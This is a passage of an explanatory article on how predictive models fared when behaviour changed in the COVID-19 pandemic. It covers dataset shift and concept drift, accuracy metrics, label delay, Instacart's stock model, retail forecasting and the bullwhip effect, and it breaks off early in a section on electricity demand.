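# Predictive model breakdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic

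## Why models trained on past data can fail when behaviour changes

A predictive model is a computer program that uses known information to estimate something unknown. For example, it might estimate tomorrow's electricity demand from the calendar and the weather forecast, or a patient's risk of dying from age and blood tests. Developers build a model by fitting it to records of past cases. By early 2020, shops, banks, grid operators and hospitals relied on such models. The COVID-19 pandemic changed how people shopped, travelled, worked and sought medical care, mostly within a few weeks. Many models fitted to data from earlier years lost accuracy or became hard to use, though some continued to work well.

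In the United States, the change in behaviour can be dated fairly exactly. Puerto Rico issued the first territorial stay-at-home order on 15 March 2020, and California issued the first state order on 19 March. By the end of May, 42 states and territories had issued mandatory orders. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, 2020) used anonymised location data from mobile devices and found that movement fell in 97.6% of the counties under such orders. The orders were probably not the only cause, since movement also fell in counties without them during the two weeks after California's order.

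US retail sales fell 8.7% in March 2020, compared with a previous record fall of 3.9% in November 2008, the Associated Press reported in *With commerce frozen, retail sales plunge unprecedented 8.7 percent* (2020). Clothing store sales fell 50.5%, while grocery store sales rose nearly 26%. Airlines carried 51% fewer passengers in March than a year earlier and 96% fewer in April, after 29 straight months of growth, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020). Bick, Blandin and Mertens found in *Commuting patterns during COVID-19 endure; minorities less likely to work from home* that the share of employed people working entirely from home rose from 8.2% in February to 35.2% in May. Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues reported in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (2020) that visits fell 42% early in the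 pandemic.

Unrelated models, such as grocery forecasts and hospital risk scores, ran into trouble in the same weeks because they all depended on people's habits. The Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, lists inventory management, fraud detection and marketing among the systems that the change in shopping disrupted. Kahn (2020) reported an early case in *This is not a drill*. Website traffic at Ocado, a British online grocer, reached about four times any previous peak. The company's security software, which uses machine learning to spot abnormal behaviour, classed the shoppers as a cyberattack and moved to block them until human managers stepped in.

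### What a model takes from the past

Write x for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution, P(x,y), gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and it splits into two parts:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, such as how many patients are old or how many shoppers order online. P(y|x) is the chance of each outcome for someone with given inputs, and training estimates it from past cases. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, notes that textbook methods assume new cases come from the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as the old ones. This assumption is often false even in ordinary times. The book's example is a spam filter that took years to develop, while the spam changed.

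Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y in the training data and their joint distribution in the data the model is used on. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x).

Researchers define concept drift differently. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "concept shift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome and, where the inputs cause the outcome, requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, counts a changed relationship as concept drift whether or not the distribution of inputs also changes. The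 last definition suits 2020 best, because the relationship and the inputs often changed together.

Suppose a model correctly gives young people a 2% risk of some illness and old people a 10% risk. In a population that is 80% young, the average risk is 3.6%. If the population becomes 80% old, which is an example of covariate shift, the average risk more than doubles to 8.4%. The model's predictions are still right for every individual, even though the rise in its average output looks alarming. Concept drift occurs if the population instead stays 80% young but the true risk for young people rises to 6%. The average risk is then 6.8%, but the model still gives 3.6%, and four fifths of its predictions are wrong.

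Covariate shift is harmless here only because the model had the link right for both groups. Amos Storkey generalises this in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, writing that a new mix of inputs does no damage if the fitted link is true everywhere. Real models are approximations, and they are least accurate where they had few training examples. Ocado's software had no record of honest customers arriving in such numbers, so it was extrapolating at that level of traffic.

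Whether an event counts as covariate shift or concept drift also depends on which inputs a model has. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022) shows that road collisions in New York City followed a steady pattern until March 2020 and then dropped suddenly. A model using only the date and the day of the week would have faced concept drift, since a Tuesday in late March brought far fewer crashes than earlier Tuesdays had. If the model also had a count of cars on the road, much of the change would have been covariate shift, which it might have handled.

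Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where the mix and the link change together, which they thought rarer than the others and so hard that they considered it "impossible to solve". *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* instead conjectures that the sources of dataset shift occur together more often than not. Hospital records from 2020 support the conjecture, at least for that year. In *Hospitalizations and Mortality From Non–SARS-CoV-2 Causes Among Medicare Beneficiaries at US Hospitals*, Dang, Thakker and colleagues (2022) counted admissions for 20 common conditions other than COVID-19 among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Admissions fell from about 356,000 in April 2019 to 201,000 in April 2020, and the mix of patients changed somewhat.

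The link between patients' records and their risk of death also changed. Dang and colleagues adjusted for age, diagnosis, 31 other illnesses and the type of hospital, and the odds of dying within 30 days were still 20% higher in the pandemic's first year than in 2019. A patient whose records would have implied a 10% risk in 2019 now faced a risk of nearly 12%. The study did not test any prediction model, and it cannot distinguish worse care from patients being sicker in ways the records missed. Either would be concept drift for a model that has only the records. The increase also varied over time. Compared with the same months of 2019, the odds were 23% higher in April to June 2020, 28% higher in the last quarter of that year, 6% higher in the spring of 2021 and 17% higher that summer.

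### Measures of performance

Several numbers can describe how well a model works, and a shift can ruin one of them while leaving another intact.

AUROC, which medical papers often call the C index, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome.

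If the unchanged two-group model is applied to 1,000 people and raises an alarm for anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it will raise one for every old person.

| Situation | Share young | True risk, young / old | Cases predicted | Cases that occur | AUROC | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80% | 2% / 10% | 36 | 36 | 0.68 | 200 |
| Population ages | 20% | 2% / 10% | 84 | 84 | 0.58 | 800 |
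| Risk of the young triples | 80% | 6% / 10% | 36 | 68 | 0.55 | 200 |
| Every risk doubles | 80% | 4% / 20% | 36 | 72 | 0.69 | 200 |

When every risk doubles, older people are still more likely to fall ill than younger people, so the ranking stays the same and AUROC barely changes. But the model is now badly calibrated, because it predicts only half the cases that occur. A hospital that uses the score only to decide whom to see first might not notice the problem, while one that uses it to plan beds would have too few.

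The reverse happens in the ageing population, where AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.58 although every predicted risk is correct. Old people now make up 79% of those who stay well, up from 19%, so most healthy people get the same high score as nearly everyone who falls ill. On its own, a lower AUROC during the pandemic is therefore weak evidence that a model's predictions had become wrong.

Real shifts seldom change every risk by the same factor. In Dang and colleagues' data, the odds of death rose 42% for pneumonia patients but did not rise for people admitted with alcohol-related diagnoses. Uneven changes like these damage a model's ranking of patients by risk as well as its calibration.

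Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will develop a complication, and a model flags 80 of them and 5% of the other 9,900. Then 14% of its 575 alarms are correct. If the complication becomes half as common and the model still flags the same proportions of patients with and without it, precision drops to about 7%. AUROC does not change, because it measures how well the model's scores separate the two groups, regardless of their sizes.

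For rare outcomes, researchers therefore often report AUPR as well. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more of the true cases but usually lowers precision, and AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of true cases caught. It reveals false alarms that AUROC can hide. However, a model that guesses scores an AUPR equal to the outcome rate, 0.01 in the example above, so AUPR may change between 2019 and 2020 only because the proportion of people who fell ill changed.

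Slow change can worsen these measures even without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was fitted to intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for patients from 2008 to 2010.

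Forecasts of quantities such as sales or electricity demand need a different measure of accuracy, usually the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). It is the average size of the error as a share of the true value, so a forecast of 110 against a true 100 is 10% off. Because the true value is the denominator, forecasts that are too high produce very large errors in a collapse. US airlines carried 76.1 million passengers in April 2019 and 3.0 million in April 2020. A forecast that repeated the 2019 figure would have been wrong by about 2,400%, while a forecast of no passengers would have been wrong by only 100%. Similarly, a forecast that repeats last month's sales is 50% off when sales double and 100% off when they halve. This makes it hard to compare percentage errors from a booming business with those from a collapsing one.

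### Label delay

All of these measures need the true outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels. Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. A shop can check a forecast of Tuesday's sales on Tuesday night, but a lender may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Some outcomes are never observed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that applicants a lender turns down leave no repayment record for fitting the next model.

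The delay between a prediction and its outcome limits how early anyone can measure a failure. If a model predicted death within 30 days of admission, nobody could fully score its predictions for patients admitted on 30 April 2020 until 30 May. In Dang and colleagues' data, April had the highest death rate of any month in the period, 13.5% compared with 8.9% to 10.2% during 2019, and the month ended before its outcomes were complete.

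While they wait, teams can monitor a model's inputs and predictions, which are available immediately. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, does this for a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Staff compare the last two weeks of inputs and predicted risks with the training data. This has caught faults. In one case, an apparent decline in tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, came from a new laboratory code that the model's software did not recognise.

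Such monitoring can miss changes that make the predictions wrong, as the two-group model shows. When the population ages, inputs and predicted risks both shift sharply, so the monitor raises a warning even though the predictions are right. When risk among the young triples, the inputs and predicted risks don't change, so the monitor gives no warning while the model misses nearly half the cases. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that after some kinds of concept drift, the data look the same as before if the labels are ignored, and argues that there is no reason to think such changes are rare.

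### Three meanings of "breakdown"

Reports from 2020 and after describe models as having broken down when quite different things had happened.

When behaviour changes, one way a model can fail is by becoming less accurate. Bennett and colleagues report that the accuracy of Instacart's predictions of whether a product would be in stock fell from 93% to 61%. The natural remedy is to refit the model to newer data once enough new labels exist.

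Another kind of failure is a flood of alarms that staff cannot handle. When the population ages in the two-group example, alarms rise from 200 to 800 per 1,000 people, and the same share of them is correct. Nurses who could visit 200 patients cannot visit 800, so the tool becomes useless even though it is no less accurate. Refitting the model would not help, because the hospital needs a higher threshold or more staff. Outsiders can easily mistake this failure for lost accuracy. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, cites a widely used sepsis alert that hospitals switched off during the pandemic and attributes this to changing patient demographics, an explanation that fits either problem.

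A model that failed during the pandemic may have been poor from the start. Developers often test a model on records from the hospital or company that supplied its training data, which makes it look better than it is. External validation, which means testing on people or places not used to build the model, often produces a lower score. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more on the area under the curve. Because losses of that size can occur without a pandemic, attributing one to the events of 2020 requires a score for the same model, among the same users, from shortly before March of that year, and ideally another from the same season of an earlier year.

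## Grocery stock, retail demand and supplier orders

Instacart is an American company whose app lets people order groceries from supermarkets owned by other companies. Workers it calls shoppers collect the items and deliver them. Because the supermarkets keep their own stock records, Instacart cannot be certain that a product is on the shelf when a customer orders it, so it uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability. In March 2020, a metric its engineers used to check this model fell from 93% to 61%. Few other retailers have published model scores from both before and after shopping behaviour changed.

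### Instacart's availability model

The model treats each product in each store as a separate item. The same carton of eggs in two supermarkets counts as two items, because one store may have run out while the other has plenty. For each item, the model estimates the probability that a shopper will find it. If the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement in advance.

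Most of the evidence about availability comes from shoppers. According to Instacart's blog post on its later redesign of the system, the company treats each item a shopper scans into the cart or marks "not found" as a signal of whether that item is in stock. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that engineers trained the model on several weeks of these records before the pandemic. The software then recalculated the availability probabilities for hundreds of millions of items about every three hours.

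From mid-March, customers who had bought toilet paper only now and then cleared stores of it almost overnight, along with wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. The model still relied on records from weeks when these goods were easy to find. This was concept drift, since the same product in the same store, with the same history of scans, had become much less likely to be there. If "several weeks" of training data meant four, three quarters of the records would still have described the old conditions a week after the change.

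Instacart's engineers quickly noticed that their item-availability model was failing because shoppers reported within hours whether each item was in the store.

It is less clear what the 93% and 61% measure. Bennett and colleagues gave them as the accuracy of the model's predictions. Vanian's article describes a metric for how many items shoppers find at a store, although it also uses the word "accuracy". The figures are probably close to what Instacart calls the found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers find.

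The found rate depends on what stores have in stock as well as on the model. A model that gives every item a 60% chance of being found is perfectly calibrated if shoppers find 60% of them, but the found rate is still only 60%. The 32-point drop therefore reflects both emptier stores and a model that was slow to register them. Instacart later confirmed that the model was partly at fault. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* reports that the model struggled to keep pace with stock levels, so the gap between predicted and actual availability widened, but it does not give the size of that gap.

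The engineers cut the training window from several weeks to at most ten days, so a week after a sudden change about 70% of the records would be new. Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine-learning director, described the shorter window to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. The engineers also recalculated the probabilities every hour and adjusted the model's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. By 9 June 2020 the score had recovered to about 85%, but stores had also had nearly three months to refill their shelves, so the changes to the model cannot account for all of the recovery.

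Instacart also found that it could respond without new training data by raising the threshold its app uses to hide items with a low estimated probability of being in stock. A low threshold gives customers a wide selection but leaves more of them without something they ordered, while a high one hides goods that are on the shelf. If the app shows everything with a score above 0.7 and items with a score of 0.75 now turn up only half the time, engineers can raise the threshold to 0.8 and hide those items at once. The model would need many new scans to learn that they had become scarce. Instacart later made it possible to set separate thresholds for each retailer, location and product category.

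The share of Instacart orders cancelled because items were out of stock spiked at the start of the pandemic. In its own experiments and analysis, Instacart found that customers whose orders arrived complete were twice as likely to order again as customers with a low found rate, and that the effect was larger for new customers. Demand surged in spring 2020 as more people turned to the app, so a low found rate probably cost the company more than in an ordinary year.

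### The redesign

A ten-day window holds little data on products that few people buy. Instacart's catalogue grew several times larger during the pandemic, until the number of items was hundreds of times the number of signals shoppers sent each day. For most items, the company had very few recent records or none.

The redesigned model varies the window by item. Its first component estimates an item's general availability from the most recent and most local sample with enough observations. For organic bananas, the last seven days in a single store may be enough. A rare product may require 180 days of data from stores across the country. Instacart built the second component with XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. It adjusts the first estimate for what shoppers have found over the past half day to 30 days, and is meant to detect a run on paper towels or a shortage of baby formula.

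The third component uses the latest shopper report. If a shopper reports an empty shelf, the software uses past restocking times for that item to estimate when it will be back. Because a single report quickly goes out of date, Instacart applies this step only to items with a report from the last ten hours, about 1% of the total. The system can also keep more than one score for an item, so a customer who orders at night for the next morning no longer sees a product marked as unavailable only because the shelf is empty at that moment.

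Instacart recalculates rarely purchased items only once a day, which it says helped cut computing costs by about 80%. It also reports that the new model did better in an online experiment. It gives no found rate for the new system, so readers can't compare it with the 61% of March 2020 or judge how well it would work in a similar shock.

### Other retailers in 2020

There are many accounts from other companies, but most lack numbers. *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, describes a firm that supplied sauces and condiments to shops in India. Bulk orders broke the predictive part of its automated inventory system, which had no spike of that size in its training data. The story comes from Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, a consultancy the supplier had asked for help, and he does not name the firm or give the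 size of the error. Heaven also heard from companies whose systems were just about working with occasional manual corrections.

Clothing companies had the opposite problem, a drop in demand. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* collects interviews with analytics directors, one of whom said the company's automated forecasting models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well." Many firms suspended their machine-learning forecasts and used moving averages (the mean of the last few periods) or the previous day's shipments. Repeating yesterday's figure is crude, but the forecast is never more than a day out of date. Other firms kept their models running and watched them closely. Lydia Hassell of the clothing manufacturer Hanesbrands oversaw more than 100,000 forecasting models, and her team switched from monthly reports on outlying predictions to weekly or more frequent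 ones. One consumer goods company used the models it kept for hurricanes.

The online clothing retailer Stitch Fix was less exposed because its algorithms only make recommendations to human stylists, who choose what to send. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reported that the company's sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% in a quarter. The stylists had to anticipate this change themselves while the algorithms lagged.

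Walmart uses a program that recommends how much of each product to order, based on stock levels, past purchases and discounts. The program's recommendations began to change more often, and staff checked them more frequently, according to an unnamed supply chain manager in The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work* (2020). This is weak evidence of failure, because frequent changes may be the right response to a month of panic buying.

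Some models failed because an input that had mattered little became important. Before 2020 customers could take fast delivery for granted, so delivery time was of little use in predicting whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy. Rael Cline, who ran Nozzle, a consultancy for companies that sell through Amazon, told Heaven that by May 2020 it had become one of the best predictors. He also noticed that Amazon's search results, which had favoured sellers who used its warehouses, now seemed to favour those who made their own deliveries. If he was right, Amazon made that change deliberately to relieve its warehouses, so it is not evidence about the accuracy of Amazon's models.

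Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* calls the pandemic's effect on trends in stay-at-home clothing "nearly impossible to foresee". Amazon's forecasts can still miss changes in demand caused by ordinary events. Inside Retail reports that they missed a surge in demand for clear backpacks across the United States from fans who needed stadium-approved bags for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour.

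### Measured forecast errors

The most detailed published comparison, *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2023), uses hourly parcel counts from the delivery platform Stuart for 294 areas of the United Kingdom from January 2019 to March 2021. Every night, Stuart forecasts the number of parcels in each hour of the next seven days to plan how many couriers it needs. A forecast that is too low loses deliveries, while one that is too high can mean paying idle couriers. Stuart estimated that forecasting one parcel too few costs about twice as much as forecasting one too many.

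Hu and colleagues first ran a statistical test for abrupt changes in each area's parcel demand. They found an average of about eleven breaks per area over the whole period, and 181 breaks on 22 and 23 March 2020 alone, as the first lockdown began. Demand dropped sharply for several weeks, then grew faster than ever, and most areas ended up with several times as many parcels as before the pandemic.

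The researchers designed a new forecasting method and compared it with others, including Prophet, the Facebook forecasting tool that Stuart was using at the time. Their error measure resembles MAPE but divides each error by the sum of the forecast and the true value, because an hour with no parcels would otherwise mean dividing by zero. To protect Stuart's data, they published errors only relative to the new method's error, which they set at 100.

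| Method | February 2019 to March 2020 | April 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat the same hour last week | 125 | 120 |
| Prophet (in use at Stuart) | 104 | 116 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 111 | 121 |
| Neural network with break detection | 107 | 106 |
| SARIMA, a traditional statistical method | 115 | 105 |
| ETS, a traditional statistical method | 107 | 102 |

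Prophet's errors were about 4% larger than the new method's in the first period and 16% larger in the second. The neural network also lost accuracy relative to the new method, perhaps in part because the researchers refitted it only once a month. The two traditional methods closed most of their accuracy gap with it. Adding break detection to the neural network removed most of its disadvantage, which suggests that its design was adequate apart from being slow to adapt.

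Stuart's forecasts did not necessarily become worse in absolute terms, and some may have improved. The new method's largest hourly errors, which came in the morning when there had been few parcels to count, fell from 80% to 45% as volumes rose. A simple model with only a trend and the usual daily and weekly patterns explained more than 85% of the variation in demand in the months before the first lockdown, about 80% during it, and close to 95% later, so demand was easier to predict after the sudden break than before it. Hu and colleagues were also comparing their own method with rivals that they ran mostly on standard settings. The first period includes the last days of March 2020, so it is not entirely pre-pandemic.

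The deterioration was clearer among consumer goods manufacturers. The 2021 edition of a yearly benchmark from E2open, which sells supply chain software, covered more than $200 billion of goods. Errors in demand planning rose by more than 20% during the pandemic. Extreme errors, where forecasts were more than double or less than half of what the manufacturer shipped, rose by more than 33%. Service levels, which reflect how reliably companies fill customers' orders, fell from 99% to 83%. In its follow-up, E2open (2024) found that errors rose by 21 percentage points for slow-selling items and 11 points for the best sellers. The company credits its own type of forecasting software with cutting errors by about a third, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

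In studies of single supply chains, forecasts did not always get worse during the pandemic. *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) tested several methods on a hierarchy of vaccine forecasts, from broad totals down to the most detailed series. Errors were significantly larger after the pandemic began, even though the models had more training data by then, and they were largest at the most detailed level. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) found that forecasts for a distribution company in Bosnia and Herzegovina were slightly more accurate for the first 12 months of the pandemic than for the 12 months before, which the study attributes mainly to the longer sales history. Neither comparison separates the effect of the extra data from the effect of the pandemic.

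JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, may be another success. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) cites research that credits the company's inventory and delivery planning systems with raising its in-stock rate for essential products by 50% in February 2020, just after the first outbreak. Keeping goods in stock depends on purchasing, warehouses and transport as well as forecasts, so the increase does not show how accurate the forecasts were.

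Researchers have since tried to account for the pandemic in sales forecasts. Sleiman, Mazyad and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context*, predict the sales pattern of a new fashion item from its attributes and then correct for the pandemic's effect. *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, a 2025 study of a Turkish women's clothing retailer, compared algorithms across product groups that the crisis had affected differently. Methods that combine many small decision trees did well in several groups, but no single algorithm was best for all of them. Such work is more useful once a crisis has produced some data than in the first week of a new one.

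### How much old data to keep

Instacart responded by discarding most of its older data. Adulyasak and colleagues generally advise against going that far, because many models need more data than a few weeks can provide and much of people's behaviour did not change. Someone who bought hot dogs in April 2020, for example, was still likely to buy buns. They recommend dividing the past into ordinary times, periods of panic buying and the steadier period that followed, then adding random samples from the earlier periods to the recent data and varying the proportions until the model performs well.

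Hu and colleagues tested a version of this compromise. When their method detects a jump in its own errors, it fits a second model using only the data since the jump. The forecast is then a weighted average of this model and one fitted to the full history. Giving more weight to the full history worked better in the calm period, and giving more weight to recent data worked better after April 2020. But the best weights were clear only with hindsight, and equal weights gave the most stable results across both periods. The second model also needs at least seven days of data after each jump, so it is unavailable when a company most wants it, and refitting earlier on less data can make a model worse.

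More data does not help if a model infers the wrong relationships from it. During the pandemic people visited supermarkets less often and bought more each time. Adulyasak and colleagues point out that a model for planning promotions could attribute the larger baskets to whatever was on offer that month and recommend the same promotions again. Some changes were also temporary, so a pricing model fitted to data from spring 2020 would have overestimated how much people would later pay for hand sanitiser.

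### Demand that sales records miss

Retailers usually train demand models on sales, which cannot exceed the stock on the shelf. If 300 people each want a pack of toilet paper and the shop has 100, it records 100 sales and no demand from the other 200 people. Statisticians call such demand data censored.

Stockouts also distort error measures. If customers wanted 300 packs but the shop had only 100 to sell, a forecast of 100 would score 0% error and a correct forecast of 300 would be 200% off. If the shop then orders the 100 packs its model predicts, it will sell them all and record another perfect forecast. E2open's extreme errors have the same problem because they compare forecasts with shipments. When a factory could not ship everything that customers ordered, an accurate forecast of demand would count as too high.

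A long run of zero sales can mean that nobody wanted the product, as with office clothes in April 2020, or that there was none to sell. A model that uses only sales data cannot distinguish the two, but stock records show which case applies. Limits such as one pack per customer also make demand look lower than it was, since a family that wanted four packs appears to have wanted one.

Shops can try to reconstruct the missing demand from the speed of sales. If 100 packs sold in the first two hours of a twelve-hour day, a steady rate would imply demand for 600. That is probably too high, because people who fear a shortage come early. Substitution is a further complication, since some customers who cannot find one brand buy another. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest combining recent rates of sale with a choice model such as the multinomial logit, which gives each option a weight and assumes that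 people choose it in proportion:

P(customer buys i) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all available options, including buying nothing)

Suppose a choice model gives brand A a weight of 3, brand B a weight of 1, and buying nothing a weight of 1. Of 100 customers, 60 buy A, 20 buy B and 20 buy nothing. If A runs out, B and buying nothing have equal weights, so 50 customers buy B. In a model trained on B's sales alone, B's popularity would appear to have more than doubled. With the choice model, an analyst can work out that customers' preferences haven't changed and that 60 of them still want A. This method depends on weights from a time when both brands were in stock, and panic buying may have changed them.

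Instacart has an advantage here because its records show when a customer ordered something that the shopper could not find. But if the threshold hides an item in the app, customers cannot order it, so fewer shoppers look for it and the company may be slow to learn that it is back on the shelf.

### How forecasts amplify orders

A shop's forecasts also affect its suppliers, who see its orders but often not its sales. Procter & Gamble executives noticed decades ago that families bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate while retailers' orders fluctuated. The company's own orders to its suppliers fluctuated even more. The executives called this increase in fluctuation along the supply chain the bullwhip effect.

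Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, show how forecasting alone can produce it. They consider a retailer who at the end of each period orders enough to bring stock, including goods on the way, up to a target. The target covers expected demand over the lead time L, the number of periods before an order arrives. The retailer estimates average demand from the last p periods, which is a moving average. If the retailer holds no extra safety stock, the order after a period with demand D is

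order = (1 + L/p) × D − (L/p) × (demand p periods earlier)

The retailer replaces what customers bought and also adjusts its target stock, because the latest sales have changed the forecast. The adjustment is larger when the lead time is long, since the new forecast applies to every period until delivery. It is also larger when p, the number of periods averaged in the forecast, is small, because each new observation then has more influence.

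If demand in each period is independent of the others, the variance of orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand, which multiplies out to

variance of orders / variance of demand = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With safety stock the ratio is at least this large. The table gives the minimum for two lead times and two training windows.

| | Window of 10 periods | Window of 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
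| Lead time of 2 periods | 1.48 | 2.50 |
| Lead time of 4 periods | 2.12 | 5.00 |

The short window that helped Instacart adapt would therefore make a retailer's orders less stable. Instacart did not have this problem because its model estimates what is on the shelf and does not order stock. Slower deliveries make orders less stable at any window length.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs a week, the lead time is two weeks, and the window is either four or ten weeks. Customers panic and buy 200 packs in week 2, then buy only 50 in each of the next two weeks while they use up what they have at home.

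| Week | Packs customers buy | Order, 4-week window | Order, 10-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 250 | 220 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 125 | 100 |

With the shorter window, the supplier's orders jump to 250 and then fall to 25. They dip again in week 6, although customers are behaving normally, because the average no longer includes the panic week. With the ten-week window, this second dip comes later and is milder, with an order of 80 in week 12. A manufacturer who forecasts from these orders would pass the distortion further up the supply chain.

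The formula assumes for simplicity that a retailer can return surplus stock free of charge, though Chen and colleagues report that simulations without this assumption gave similar results. The amplification is smaller if high demand in one period tends to follow high demand in the previous one. It disappears if the retailer never changes the target, but keeping the target fixed would be dangerous when demand has really shifted. Forecasts and lead times are only two of the five causes of amplification that Chen and colleagues list. The others are batch ordering, price promotions, and shortages. In a shortage, retailers may order more than they need because they expect the supplier to ration goods by order size.

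The effect is common but usually smaller than in the table. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that, for about two thirds of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The amplification averaged 15.8% of the variability of demand, with a median of 6.7%. These company-wide quarterly figures hide some of the swings in weekly orders for single products, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

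One remedy is to give suppliers the sales data as well as the orders. In a theoretical paper, Drezner, Simchi-Levi and colleagues find that this reduces the amplification without eliminating it. A manufacturer that knows what customers bought last week must still forecast demand over its own lead time, and its orders change whenever it revises that forecast.

### Forecasts, factories and shipping

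Much of the disruption in shops would have happened even with perfect forecasts, and toilet paper is the clearest case. Fortune's *the challenge of plumbing the toilet paper pipeline* (2020) notes that Amazon's skill at holding only as much stock as its customers needed became a weakness in the shortage. Adding a paper production line also costs far more than increasing detergent output. Procter & Gamble planned to use data to get earlier warnings of such shocks. A few weeks' more warning could have helped it build up stock, but not build a paper line. Instacart likewise lists supply chain disruptions and labour shortages among the reasons that stock levels fluctuated.

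The shortage of chips for cars looks like the bullwhip effect on a larger scale. When car sales collapsed in spring 2020, carmakers closed plants and cut their chip orders. Chipmakers shifted to supplying makers of computers and other electronics, whose sales were rising. Car sales then recovered faster than carmakers had planned for, and in 2021 a lack of chips halted production lines around the world.

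Chips take months to make, so L is large. If a carmaker ordered 26 weeks ahead and averaged the last 13 weeks of sales, L/p would be 2, and the formula would give an order of three times the latest week's sales minus twice the sales of 13 weeks earlier. If sales fell by more than a third over those 13 weeks, the result would be negative, so the formula does predict that carmakers would cancel existing orders. But it assumes that cancelling carries no penalty, and carmakers who cancelled lost their place in the queue. It also cannot show that forecasting software was responsible, because managers had closed the plants, which then needed no chips whatever a model predicted.

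In spring 2022, the large US retailers Target and Walmart reported more stock than they could sell at full price, and they cut prices to clear it. The excess was partly due to a failure to predict demand. Shoppers who had spent heavily on furniture and household goods during the pandemic were returning to travel and eating out, and higher food and fuel prices left them with less to spend.

Shorter delivery times could have produced a surplus even if the forecasts had been right. A retailer that sells 100 units a week and allows 12 weeks for delivery, for example, might keep 1,200 units in stock or on the way. If delivery times return to six weeks, it needs only 600, but the other 600, equal to six weeks of sales, still arrive.

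## Electricity demand during the lockdowns

Errors in electricity demand forecasts during the pandemic were unusually well measured. Grid operators record nearly all the electricity people use and learn within a day or so whether a forecast was right, whereas shops record only what they sell, which can be less than customers wanted. Much of the grid data is public, so researchers could test many forecasting methods on the same lockdown days and compare their accuracy with that before March 2020.

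Operators can store little electricity compared with what customers use, so they need forecasts to match power stations' output to demand from moment to moment. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, point out that overestimating demand makes companies pay for reserves they don't need, while underestimating the peak can be disastrous.

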